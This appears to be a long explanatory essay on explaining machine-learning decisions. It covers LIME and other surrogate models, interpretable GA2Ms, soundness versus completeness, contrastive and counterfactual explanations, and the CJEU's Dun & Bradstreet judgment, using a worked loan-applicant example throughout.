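Ribeiro and colleagues say that no weighted sum may be a faithful explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case in question. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error and showing it to the user. They also point out that the choice of vocabulary can make the method fail. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of image regions can explain its decisions, since the tint covers the whole image.

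LIME remains popular. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 21,000 papers that cite the original and reviews the many variants that try to fix it. Repeated runs on the same case can give different explanations, because LIME alters the inputs at random. The altered inputs may also be a poor sample of how the black box behaves near the case, and the surrogate may be too simple to fit that behaviour. Knab and colleagues note that when an explanation changes between runs, the explainee cannot tell whether the method or the model is unstable.

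Several proposed fixes replace the weighted sum. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that a surrogate must be simple but also have enough capacity to follow the black box's local boundary. Ana's weighted sum lacks that capacity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear surrogates had significantly lower error than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. Lower error means closer agreement with the black box, but a user may find a curve harder to read than a list of weights.

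Even an imperfect surrogate can help find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Measuring accuracy did not reveal this fault, because the test data came from the same source and had the same pattern.

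Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* reproduces the results of another experiment with LIME, on a bad classifier for telling huskies from wolves. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier at first and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so part of the change might have come from a second look at the pictures. To expose the classifier's flaw, the explanation only had to show that snow mattered, so a small error in the weight it gave to snow would have done no harm.

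*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents BETA, a method that uses optimisation to build global explanations. BETA searches for a small set of if-then rules that imitates the black box over all cases. It rewards agreement with the black box and coverage of many cases, and penalises long conditions and overlapping rules. It also caps the number of rules and the length of each. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so BETA uses a search guaranteed to reach at least roughly a fifth of the best possible score.

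BETA's rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a group of cases, and inner rules explain the decisions within it. For the loan model, such a set could read:

- if the record is clean, approve applicants who have a stable job or low debt;
- if the record is flawed, approve applicants who have a guarantor and low debt.

This matches all 16 decisions, and Ana needs only the first line. On the records of about 33,000 people, some diagnosed with depression, BETA's rules agreed with a neural network more often than rival rule sets of the same size did. A user can also choose the outer conditions, for example by asking how the network treats smokers.

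*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that approximates a black box with high fidelity over some region of inputs. It uses logical rules, which translate easily into sentences, to imitate networks trained on people's tastes in recipes. Methods for explaining models have changed more than this definition, which still leaves people to decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation.

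### Models short enough to read

The premise that a complete trace is too complex to follow is false for some models. Weld and Bansal's main example is the GA2M, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which is the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It computes its output as

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ converts one feature, such as age, into a contribution to the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A person can inspect every fⱼ as a graph and every fᵢⱼ as a coloured grid.

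A GA2M can reproduce the loan model exactly. It gives an applicant one point for having both a clean record and a stable job, one for both a clean record and low debt, and one for both a guarantor and low debt. It approves anyone with at least one point, so it rejects Ana, who has none.

No scorecard that awards points for single facts can reproduce all of the model's decisions. The model refuses Ana, whose only merits are a clean record and a guarantor, and a second applicant with only a stable job and low debt. It approves a third applicant with only a clean record and a stable job, and a fourth with only a guarantor and low debt. The two refused applicants have the same four merits between them as the two approved ones, so any scorecard would give both pairs the same combined total. The refused applicants therefore cannot both fall below the threshold while the approved applicants both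 reach it. For the same reason, no choice of weights could have made LIME's sum right about everyone.

The pneumonia model had 56 components, and its graphs showed several oddities besides the lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. Predicted risk rose suddenly at age 86 and fell again after 100. Weld and Bansal guess that doctors treat patients less aggressively when their "time has come", and more aggressively once they reach 100. A doctor who disagrees with a curve can redraw it, which changes the model's predictions. Editing a surrogate does not change the black box it approximates, and Weld and Bansal doubt that anyone will find a general method for translating such edits into changes to the black box.

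Setting asthma's contribution to zero stopped the model from treating the disease as protective. But asthma should, if anything, raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, so zero is probably still too low for an untreated patient. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature that records whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retraining, so that the model could attribute the lower risk to treatment. The graph showed what the model had learned, but either fix depended on someone with medical knowledge recognising that it was dangerous.

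Rudin thinks that models like this should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and she calls it a myth that doing so necessarily reduces accuracy. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. She points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any given dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm could.

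Simplicity can also prevent errors in a model's inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the roughly 130 inputs to COMPAS, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. A judge who receives only a score is unlikely to notice an error, but anyone can check a rule that uses a person's age and number of past crimes.

These are good reasons to try an interpretable model first, but they don't show that one will always be available, particularly for text and images. A GA2M can have a graph for every pair of features, so a thousand features could produce almost half a million graphs. Even if each graph were easy to read, there might be too many to understand as a whole. Someone could check the graphs in order of importance, but Weld and Bansal say it isn't clear how to measure importance.

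Some researchers now train neural networks in which most connection weights are zero, so that the part responsible for a narrow task is small enough to trace. This narrows the gap between the two kinds of model. But a network that can do thousands of tasks may contain thousands of such parts, and it may have no readable description as a whole even if each part is readable. Weld and Bansal's premise would then still hold for global explanations but be weaker for local ones.

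### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

The other premise, that any simplification sacrifices faithfulness, confuses incompleteness with unsoundness. A simplification always leaves something out but need not state anything false.

Suppose the lender tells Ana, "We refuse everyone who has high debt and no stable job." This explanation leaves out half the facts and doesn't cover the other 12 applicants, but it is true of all four applicants it describes, and Ana learns from it which faults led to her refusal. The clean-record rule is just as short but is false of four people; the difference is that the lender's explanation covers fewer cases.

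*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests explanations of this kind on two credit datasets and one loan dataset. Each explanation reveals part of the true model, and everyone who fits it should get the same favourable decision. The paper's own explanations had no exceptions. LIME's explanations, used as rules in the same way, had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. This test is slightly harsh on LIME, which approximates the model around one case and isn't meant to give a rule for others. But a customer who received LIME's list of reasons might well take it as a rule.

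An explanation that is true but incomplete can serve the lender more than the applicant. The lender could choose a true sentence that reveals as little as possible, and Ana would have no grounds to call it false. Soundness protects her from wrong beliefs, but it doesn't require the lender to tell her the fact she most needs.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how accurate it is, and how large a domain it describes. Weld and Bansal mention a later algorithm by Ribeiro and colleagues that searches for short rules that balance faithfulness against the number of cases they cover. An explanation can therefore often be both simple and faithful if it covers fewer cases.

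How much a faithful explanation can leave out depends on the model. Imagine a lender that checks 1,000 facts about each applicant and refuses anyone with more than 500 faults. Each fault counts equally, so no set of fewer than 501 guarantees a refusal. A short letter could truthfully tell an applicant that three particular faults counted against her, but correcting them would reverse the decision only if she had 503 faults or fewer. Otherwise, the brief explanation would be true but not useful. Weld and Bansal's conclusion still holds for models like this, in which many factors each contribute a little, and some large networks may work that way.

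Rudin makes the stronger claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against a surrogate meant to reproduce the whole model. It does not apply to the sentence about high debt and no stable job, which is entirely true but cannot replace the model because it does not cover most applicants.

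Rudin's point about error rates is harder to answer. A surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt all of them. Even when the two agree, they may use different facts. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race even if COMPAS never did. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

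She also gives an example in which omission alone ruins an explanation. One heat map highlights the dog in a photograph as evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky, and another highlights nearly the same area as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Both maps may accurately show which part of the picture the network used, but they leave out how the network used it, which is what anyone would want to know.

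### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often use false simplifications. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which engineers rely on even though it is inaccurate at very large and very small scales. GPS, for instance, would be too inaccurate if it ignored general relativity. On this view, a false statement in a surrogate is no worse than a false assumption in an engineer's calculation, provided that the user knows where it stops working. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that surrogates for AI systems usually don't meet this condition, because developers rarely test the limits of their approximations and a lay person who receives one as an explanation can't know those limits.

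An example adapted from Miller illustrates the problem with linear surrogates. Someone thinks that an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If she hears that it has three wings, she will probably assume that a bee has lost one. If she hears that it has two, she may decide that it is a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. How much wings matter to her judgement depends on how many are missing and on the legs, so the single number that a linear surrogate gives cannot capture it.

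The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates as idealisations, deliberate distortions like those physicists make when they ignore friction. Another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, argues that the field needs to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. Both have a point, because whether a distortion is acceptable depends partly on what the explainer says about it. Ana's LIME weights are false about some applicants, but a loan officer who knew that they held only for people much like Ana could use them safely. If the lender sent the same weights to Ben without that warning, he would form a false belief about how to get a loan.

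Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, supports the more ambitious reply that an explanation can leave out nearly everything in a system and still correctly describe how it works. A computer that runs the loan rule performs a huge number of electrical operations. The description "It checks whether she has a stable job or low debt" mentions none of them, but it is true of the computer at a higher level, and we can use it to predict correctly what the computer will do if an engineer changes the stored answer.

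One objection to such accounts is that they are not unique, as Méloux and colleagues found with their tiny network. The more freedom a researcher has in deciding which pattern of activity counts as a "yes", the less a successful match proves. Abstraction also succeeds only if the system has a simple structure at some level. Programmers build computers and software that way, but training does not guarantee that a network will have such a structure. Causal abstraction therefore shows that simplicity and faithfulness are compatible in principle, but researchers have to test by experiment whether they are compatible for a given network.

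### How much detail people can use

All of this assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when explanations become less sound or less complete. They built a music recommender that searched the habits of about 200,000 listeners for people with tastes like the participant's and picked artists those people played. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of questions about features such as a song's loudness and tempo, voted on which songs to suggest.

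Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs. They received paper explanations in one of four versions.

| Version | Explanation of the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Chart of the whole process | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High soundness, high completeness | a sample of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes | 4 |
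| Medium soundness, medium completeness | one tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 | yes | no | 5 |
| High soundness, low completeness | a sample of the real trees | 5 | no | no | 4 |
| Low soundness, high completeness | one tree with a single question | 15 | yes | yes | 4 |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it, and they completed a questionnaire at the end. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted each participant's incorrect statements from the correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4, and three of the top four scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

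Completeness appeared to matter more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They also named fewer features that it did not use, averaging 4.6 compared with 6.3. Sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the worst scores, and participants who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the others. However, the three participants with the lowest trust scores were all in the group with complete but unsound explanations. One of them couldn't understand why the sheet kept citing only loudness.

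The study had only four or five people in each group, too few to establish much, and Kulesza and colleagues present it as qualitative. The scoring may also have favoured completeness, because participants earned credit for describing how the system chose artists, and only the two high-completeness groups received a chart explaining this. The result also does not show that people can do without soundness. A tree with a single question leaves out every other feature, so the "unsound" version was also incomplete about the songs. Its group may have scored well because of the chart.

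The finding is some evidence against making explanations as short as possible, but it doesn't refute Weld and Bansal. The experiment compared explanations simplified to different degrees, and even the fullest showed only a handful of the 100 trees, in sessions of up to two hours. The recommender was also tiny compared with a modern neural network.

Miller's much-cited review misreports this study in two ways, making it look like evidence for a trade-off that it did not find. Miller writes that the researchers trained the recommender to make less correct recommendations by using progressively simpler models. But all participants had the same recommender, and the simpler models served only to explain it. Miller also writes that the fullest explanations improved understanding at the expense of cost and benefit. But Kulesza and colleagues reported that participants who received those explanations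 thought them well worth the effort, and that only participants with complete but unsound explanations rated the balance of cost and benefit higher.

Participants could not tell unsound explanations from incomplete ones. They rated separately whether the explanations were accurate (sound) and whether they included everything important (complete), and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People given unsound but complete explanations even rated them slightly more sound than complete. A person who senses that something is wrong with an explanation may therefore not know whether to ask for more detail or to doubt the detail she already has.

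Miller takes three principles from the group's later work: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. Stumpf's list also includes being iterative, so that people receive the detail in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* supports this fourth principle. People who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in much more of it than those who saw summaries, and reported a similar mental load. Those who received all the detail at once did not consistently produce better critiques than the summary groups. Participants still preferred the summaries because they found them more comfortable.

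## Contrastive explanations: why this outcome and not another

The explanation "We refuse everyone who has high debt and no stable job" is both short and true because it covers only four of the sixteen possible applicants. An explainer can also keep an answer short by answering a narrower question. Someone who asks why the model refused Ana usually has a comparison in mind, such as the approval Ana expected or a neighbour who got a loan. The explainer can then leave out every cause that doesn't affect that comparison.

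### The difference condition

A year after his review, Miller (2018) tried to define this kind of answer precisely in *Contrastive Explanation*. He builds on philosophical work that includes an example from Alan Garfinkel. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton's answer was true, but it addressed the wrong foil, explaining why he robbed banks rather than other places.

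Once the foil is clear, the explainer has to decide which cause to cite. David Lewis proposed citing an event in the history of the fact that would not have been in the history of the foil, if the foil had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

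Peter Lipton's difference condition avoids this problem. It requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P for which no corresponding event actually occurred for Q. The Monash invitation therefore explains the trip only if Oxford did not send one too.

Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, thought that contrast added nothing, because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that a person can answer the contrastive question without knowing all the causes. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. In his simplified table, bees and flies both have six legs and five compound eyes, but bees have a stinger and four wings, while flies have two wings and no stinger. Someone who knows only that the animal in the picture has four wings can explain why the program classified it as a bee rather than a fly, but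 she cannot fully explain why it classified the animal as a bee, because that also depended on the legs, eyes and stinger.

### Comparing Ana with other applicants

Miller defines two kinds of contrastive question separately. "Why did the model refuse Ana rather than approve her?" is about one case and a hypothetical alternative, so the explainer has to work out what could have led to an approval. "Why did the model refuse Ana but approve Cara?" is about two actual decisions, so the explainer can look at what led to Cara's approval.

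Suppose that Ana knows two people who got loans, Cara and Dev.

| | Record | Guarantor | Stable job | Debt | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | clean | yes | no | high | refuse |
| Cara | clean | no | yes | high | approve |
| Dev | flawed | yes | no | low | approve |

Ana differs from Dev in her debt and her record. Her record is better than his, so the explanation must be her debt. Unlike Cara, Ana has a guarantor but no stable job. The guarantor could only have helped her, so the explanation must be her lack of a stable job.

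Germund Hesslow's account of explanation, which Miller also reviews, gives a way to check these answers. Hesslow asks why a barn caught fire. The fire needed both oxygen and the lit cigarette that someone dropped, but other barns contain oxygen and do not burn. He therefore sets two requirements. If the cause had been present in the comparison cases, they would have had the same outcome, and if it had been absent from this case, the outcome would not have occurred. High debt meets both when the comparison is with Dev, since the model would refuse him if his debt were high and approve Ana if hers were low. The lack of a stable job fails, because Dev has no stable job either and still got his loan. When the comparison is with Cara, the lack of a stable job passes and high debt fails.

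Both answers are true but incomplete. If Ana asks why the model refused her when it approved both Cara and Dev, neither high debt nor the lack of a stable job passes Hesslow's test alone, but the combination does. The same combination passes when Ana is compared with all eight applicants the model approves. In this model, the broadest comparison therefore requires only one more fact than the narrowest.

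People also compare decisions made at different times. If the lender refused Ana this year after approving her last year, her circumstances may have changed, or the lender may have retrained its model. Miller's most general definition allows an explanation to cite differences in the model as well as in the facts.

### A formal definition

Miller builds on the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who represent a system as variables linked by equations. In their account, roughly, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those facts would have prevented it, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values, and if every fact in the set is needed. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

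Let φ be the fact, ψ the foil and X a set of variables. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of φ rather than ψ if:

1. X = x is a partial cause of φ in the actual case;
2. ψ did not happen;
3. in some hypothetical case that the model allows, X = y would be a partial cause of ψ;
4. x and y have no values in common;
5. no larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Miller adapted the fourth condition from one of Lipton's. When someone asks why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", this condition rules out the legs and eyes, which are the same for both animals. Two pairs remain, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. When the question compares two actual cases, the explainer uses the causes of the other case's outcome and doesn't need a hypothetical case.

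For Ana, the definition gives ⟨high debt, low debt⟩ and ⟨no stable job, stable job⟩. Her clean record and her guarantor fail the first condition because they did not contribute to her refusal. Either change alone would have got Ana her loan, whereas both the stinger and the wings would have to change to get the answer "fly". The pairs don't show this difference, so if the lender sent Ana only the pairs, she could not tell whether she needed one change or both. She could not tell from LIME's weighted sum either.

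Miller's definition of a contrastive explanation also takes account of what the explainee knows, since an explanation has to tell her something she was unsure of. The simplest form of the definition applies to someone who knows how the model works but not all the facts of the case. Ana, by contrast, knows her own debt and job but needs to find out how the model uses them.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), a reply to Miller, draws attention to a simpler form of his definition, which he had proved equivalent. The explainer takes an ordinary explanation of the fact and an ordinary explanation of the foil, and keeps the variables whose values differ. According to the reply, the strength of this form is that it is easier to grasp, and its weakness is that it makes contrastive explanation depend on non-contrastive explanation. Contrast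 helps an explainer decide which causes to leave out, but under this definition she must first find some causes, which may be the hardest part with a large neural network.

### How much a narrower question saves

Contrastive explanations offer a way around the conflict that Weld and Bansal expected between simplicity and faithfulness. Miller describes a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. If a user asks why it said "crow", the explanation should mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, but if she asks why it said "crow" rather than "magpie", she already knows that the animal is a bird and needs to hear only about the colouring and wingspan. This shorter explanation is true and fully answers her question.

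This is the best argument for contrast, and it works well when the fact and the foil are close. Miller, following Lipton, expects this to be common, because people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow and not a magpie than why it is not an emu. In the earlier example, the lender checks 1,000 facts and refuses anyone with more than 500 faults. If an applicant with 501 faults compares herself with somebody who has the same faults except one, a single fact explains the different decisions. But an applicant with 600 faults differs from somebody with 400 on at least 200 facts, and no short list of these explains the two decisions.

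Contrasting outcomes also doesn't simplify an explanation when only two outcomes are possible, because "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is no narrower than "Why did you refuse me?" For a yes-or-no decision such as Ana's, a simpler explanation has to come from comparing her with another applicant. The lender may not be free to tell her about Cara's finances, but it could invent an applicant for the comparison.

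### Finding the contrast inside a network

When a classifier chooses among several labels, the foil does narrow the question. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to isolate the part of a network's internal state that determines the choice between two particular labels.

Their method uses the last step of the computation. By then the network has turned the input text into a list of numbers, the vector h. It also has a vector of weights for each label, and it scores a label by multiplying the two vectors together, number by number, and adding up the results. The label with the highest score wins. To compare the fact with the foil, the researchers subtract one set of weights from the other:

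u = w(fact) − w(foil).

The network scores the fact higher than the foil exactly when u · h is positive. Any component of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot affect which score is higher. The researchers remove these components by projecting h onto u, which gives (uuᵀ / uᵀu)h.

They then remove a factor from the input or from h, and measure how far the preference for the fact moves:

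δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)].

Here p and q are the network's probabilities before and after the removal. A positive δ means that the factor favoured the fact over this foil. The calculation doesn't use other labels.

Jacovi and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second. Such models are known to take shortcuts, such as tending to predict "entailment" when all the important words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing the information about shared words lowered the model's preference for "entailment" over "neutral" by 0.433, but its preference for "entailment" over "contradiction" by only 0.006. Shared words are therefore a good explanation of why the model chose "entailment" rather than "neutral", but a very poor explanation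 of why it didn't choose "contradiction". A list of important factors with no foil would have hidden this difference. Negation in the second sentence favoured "contradiction" over "entailment" by 0.195, and over "neutral" by 0.051.

To test the method, the researchers trained a model on texts containing planted tokens that gave away the label, and the method correctly picked out those tokens. The projection is exact, but it covers only the network's last step. It does not show how the network builds h, which is where most of the computation happens. The procedure for removing a concept erases only the traces that a linear classifier can detect. Jacovi and colleagues warn that even if removing a concept has no effect, the network may still have used it in an earlier layer.

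A language model chooses each word from a large vocabulary, so each choice has many possible foils. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) cautions that deleting parts of the input and rerunning the model may take too much computation when the input is long and there are many foils. It proposes instead using gradients to estimate how sensitive the choice between two words is to each input word.

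### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a model produced one output instead of another. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation, which shows someone how to get the other output by describing a change to the input that would have produced it. An example of a counterfactual is "If your debt had been low, we would have approved the loan."

Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method from earlier work by Wachter, which looks for the altered case c that solves

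min over c, max over λ, of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x).

Here x is the original case, c is the altered case, f(c) is the model's output for c, and T is the output the applicant wants. The first term is a penalty for missing T, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Maximising over λ makes the penalty for any miss so large that the search must find a case whose output is T. The second term, d(c, x), is the distance between c and x. The result is the smallest change to x that produces T.

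Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactuals to fitting a surrogate model, because the explainer can run the original model on the altered case and see exactly what it does. A counterfactual that a language model writes about its own answer lacks this assurance unless somebody runs the altered case. Mittelstadt and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that it returns a single altered case, which may not be one the applicant cares about.

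If distance is the number of facts changed, Ana has two nearest counterfactuals, low debt and a stable job. The formula gives them the same score, but paying off the debt is the safer plan, although it may take longer. If she pays it off and later misses a payment, which makes her record flawed, the model will still approve her because of her guarantor. If she instead finds a stable job but still has high debt, the same missed payment will lead the model to refuse her. She can't know this unless she learns more about the rule than either counterfactual contains.

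Listing every minimal counterfactual works for Ana, who has two, but would not work for the lender with 1,000 facts. An applicant with 503 faults could get a loan by correcting any three of them, so there would be about 21 million equally short explanations.

Whoever chooses among the possible explanations has some power over the applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer could choose an explanation to discourage people from contesting a decision. Suppose Ana does have a stable job, but a clerk recorded it wrongly. The lender could truthfully tell her that low debt would have changed the result. She would then have no reason to check the entry about her job, which she could have challenged successfully.

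A counterfactual may also reveal nothing about how the model works. Every counterfactual that is true of the lender's rule program is also true of its table program, although the two work differently.

The method that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe is supposed to favour altered cases that are likely to occur in the real world. This is sensible for advice, because an applicant cannot become ten years younger. But an impossible change can still be worth knowing about. An applicant who is told "The model would have approved you if you had been a man" cannot act on it as advice, but has strong grounds for a complaint. Similarly, a doctor using the pneumonia model could learn a great deal from being told that it would have rated a patient as safer if she had had asthma. A search that discards impossible changes would hide both faults.

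Even a feasible change might not lead to the promised result, because counterfactuals are reliable only while the model stays the same. If Ana spends two years paying off her debt, the lender may by then have a new model that rejects anyone without a stable job. The explanation she received would still be true of the old model. No explanation method can settle whether the lender should honour it, because that depends on the lender's obligations.

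### Guessing what the person had in mind

Jacovi and colleagues point out that when an explanation does not state its foil (the alternative to the actual outcome), the person receiving it may assume a different one. An explainer who can hold a conversation can ask which alternative she means, or let her change it, instead of having to guess.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, observe that existing methods commonly choose the foil based on the model, for example by taking the nearest alternative that would have changed its decision. This foil may not be what the user expected. Buçinca and colleagues instead chose the foil by predicting what the user was likely to get wrong.

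In their experiment, people chose which of seven exercises was best for each fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes group and indoor activities. The researchers had fitted a model to lay people's unaided choices, and it predicted that many would pick resistance training for her. The AI system recommended pilates. Its contrastive explanation was that pilates would do more for her flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle. The one-sided version listed every reason for pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors, and did not mention resistance training.

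Each of the 628 participants answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with one version of the system, then another 5 alone. The researchers simulated the system and set it to be right 71.4% of the time, whereas unaided people in earlier trials were right about 30% of the time. The table shows participants' scores on the final five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the system's wrong advice.

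| Version | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

Participants who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. While they had help, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 58% correct, respectively). Buçinca and colleagues tested only one task and did not check whether participants remembered what they had learned.

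There is weaker evidence that choosing the right foil improved learning. The predicted foil did better than a random one, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The participant's own answer should have been the perfect foil, yet it produced no more learning than the predicted one. One possible reason is that people in that group saw a contrast only when they had disagreed with the system. They also had to answer before reading why they were wrong, and they reported feeling less competent and less free than those who saw the predicted foil.

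None of the contrastive versions reduced over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this was because the foil was an even worse choice whenever the system's advice was wrong. A contrastive explanation can be true and still draw attention away from a better option. One exercise may suit Natalie better than another when a third would suit her better than either, and a person comparing the first two may not think of the third.

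The experiment also tested whether explanations teach people about exercise, not whether they reveal how a model reached its answer. The researchers made the simulated system err by having it recommend what a lay person would probably pick, but they generated the reasons from weights fitted to an expert's judgements, so those reasons had not produced the advice. The study is good evidence that a well-chosen contrast can help people learn, but it is not evidence about faithfulness.

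### What a court asked for

In the Austrian credit case, a court had to say what an adequate explanation is. The customer, identified in the judgment as CK, had been refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet then told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

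An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives CK a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and simple, and makes no exception for models where the two conflict.

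The judgment also suggests that the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. The judgment offers this as one acceptable method, although the Agence Europe summary made it sound like an obligation. Applied to every fact in the loan model, the method would serve Ana well. She would learn that low debt or a stable job would have changed the decision, and that a flawed record or the loss of her guarantor would not. For an applicant to the lender with 1,000 facts, it might be worthless, since changing any one fact would usually not change the decision. The judgment does not say what that lender should do, or whether a company may mention one change and omit another.

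A counterfactual would not have answered CK's most obvious question, which was why the score she received was good when the one the operator received was bad. That question contrasts two procedures, and if both used the same data, no change to her data would explain the difference. The Court of Justice of the European Union holds that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, and that CK is also entitled to understand the difference between the two results.

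Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The regulator or court can then check the explanation against the system, which CK could not have done from what Dun & Bradstreet had sent her. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but the Viennese court saw clear signs that the information she had received did not match the facts.

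## Explanations chosen because people find them convincing

Choosing a foil shortens the list of causes, but it can leave more than one. High debt and the lack of a stable job each help to explain why the lender refused Ana rather than approving her, and a clerk who can give only one reason has to choose between them. Miller reviews experiments on how people make such choices. Some of their criteria depend on what caused the event, while others depend on what the listener already believes or finds satisfying. A system that selects explanations by the second kind of criteria may tell people what they want to hear.

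### How people pick one cause from many

In a short fictional story, a teenager who has taken drugs drives a truck into the car of a Mr Jones and kills him. The psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of the story has more than 20 events and 30 causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some people that Jones had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had left earlier than usual. They then asked everyone to imagine being his relatives and finish a sentence beginning "If only". The first group more often wished away the route, and the second group more often wished away the early start. When participants imagined being the driver's relatives instead, they more often wished away something the driver had done. The cause people picked for the same crash depended on what was unusual and on whose relatives they imagined being.

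Hilton and Slugoski illustrate the preference for unusual causes with the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both. Every shuttle launches through oxygen, but most do not have faulty seals. Hilton adds that the oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one, so in this case people prefer the less certain cause. Similarly, if most applicants had high debt and few lacked a stable job, the clerk would probably cite Ana's lack of a stable job rather than her debt, even though the model treats the two faults in her case alike.

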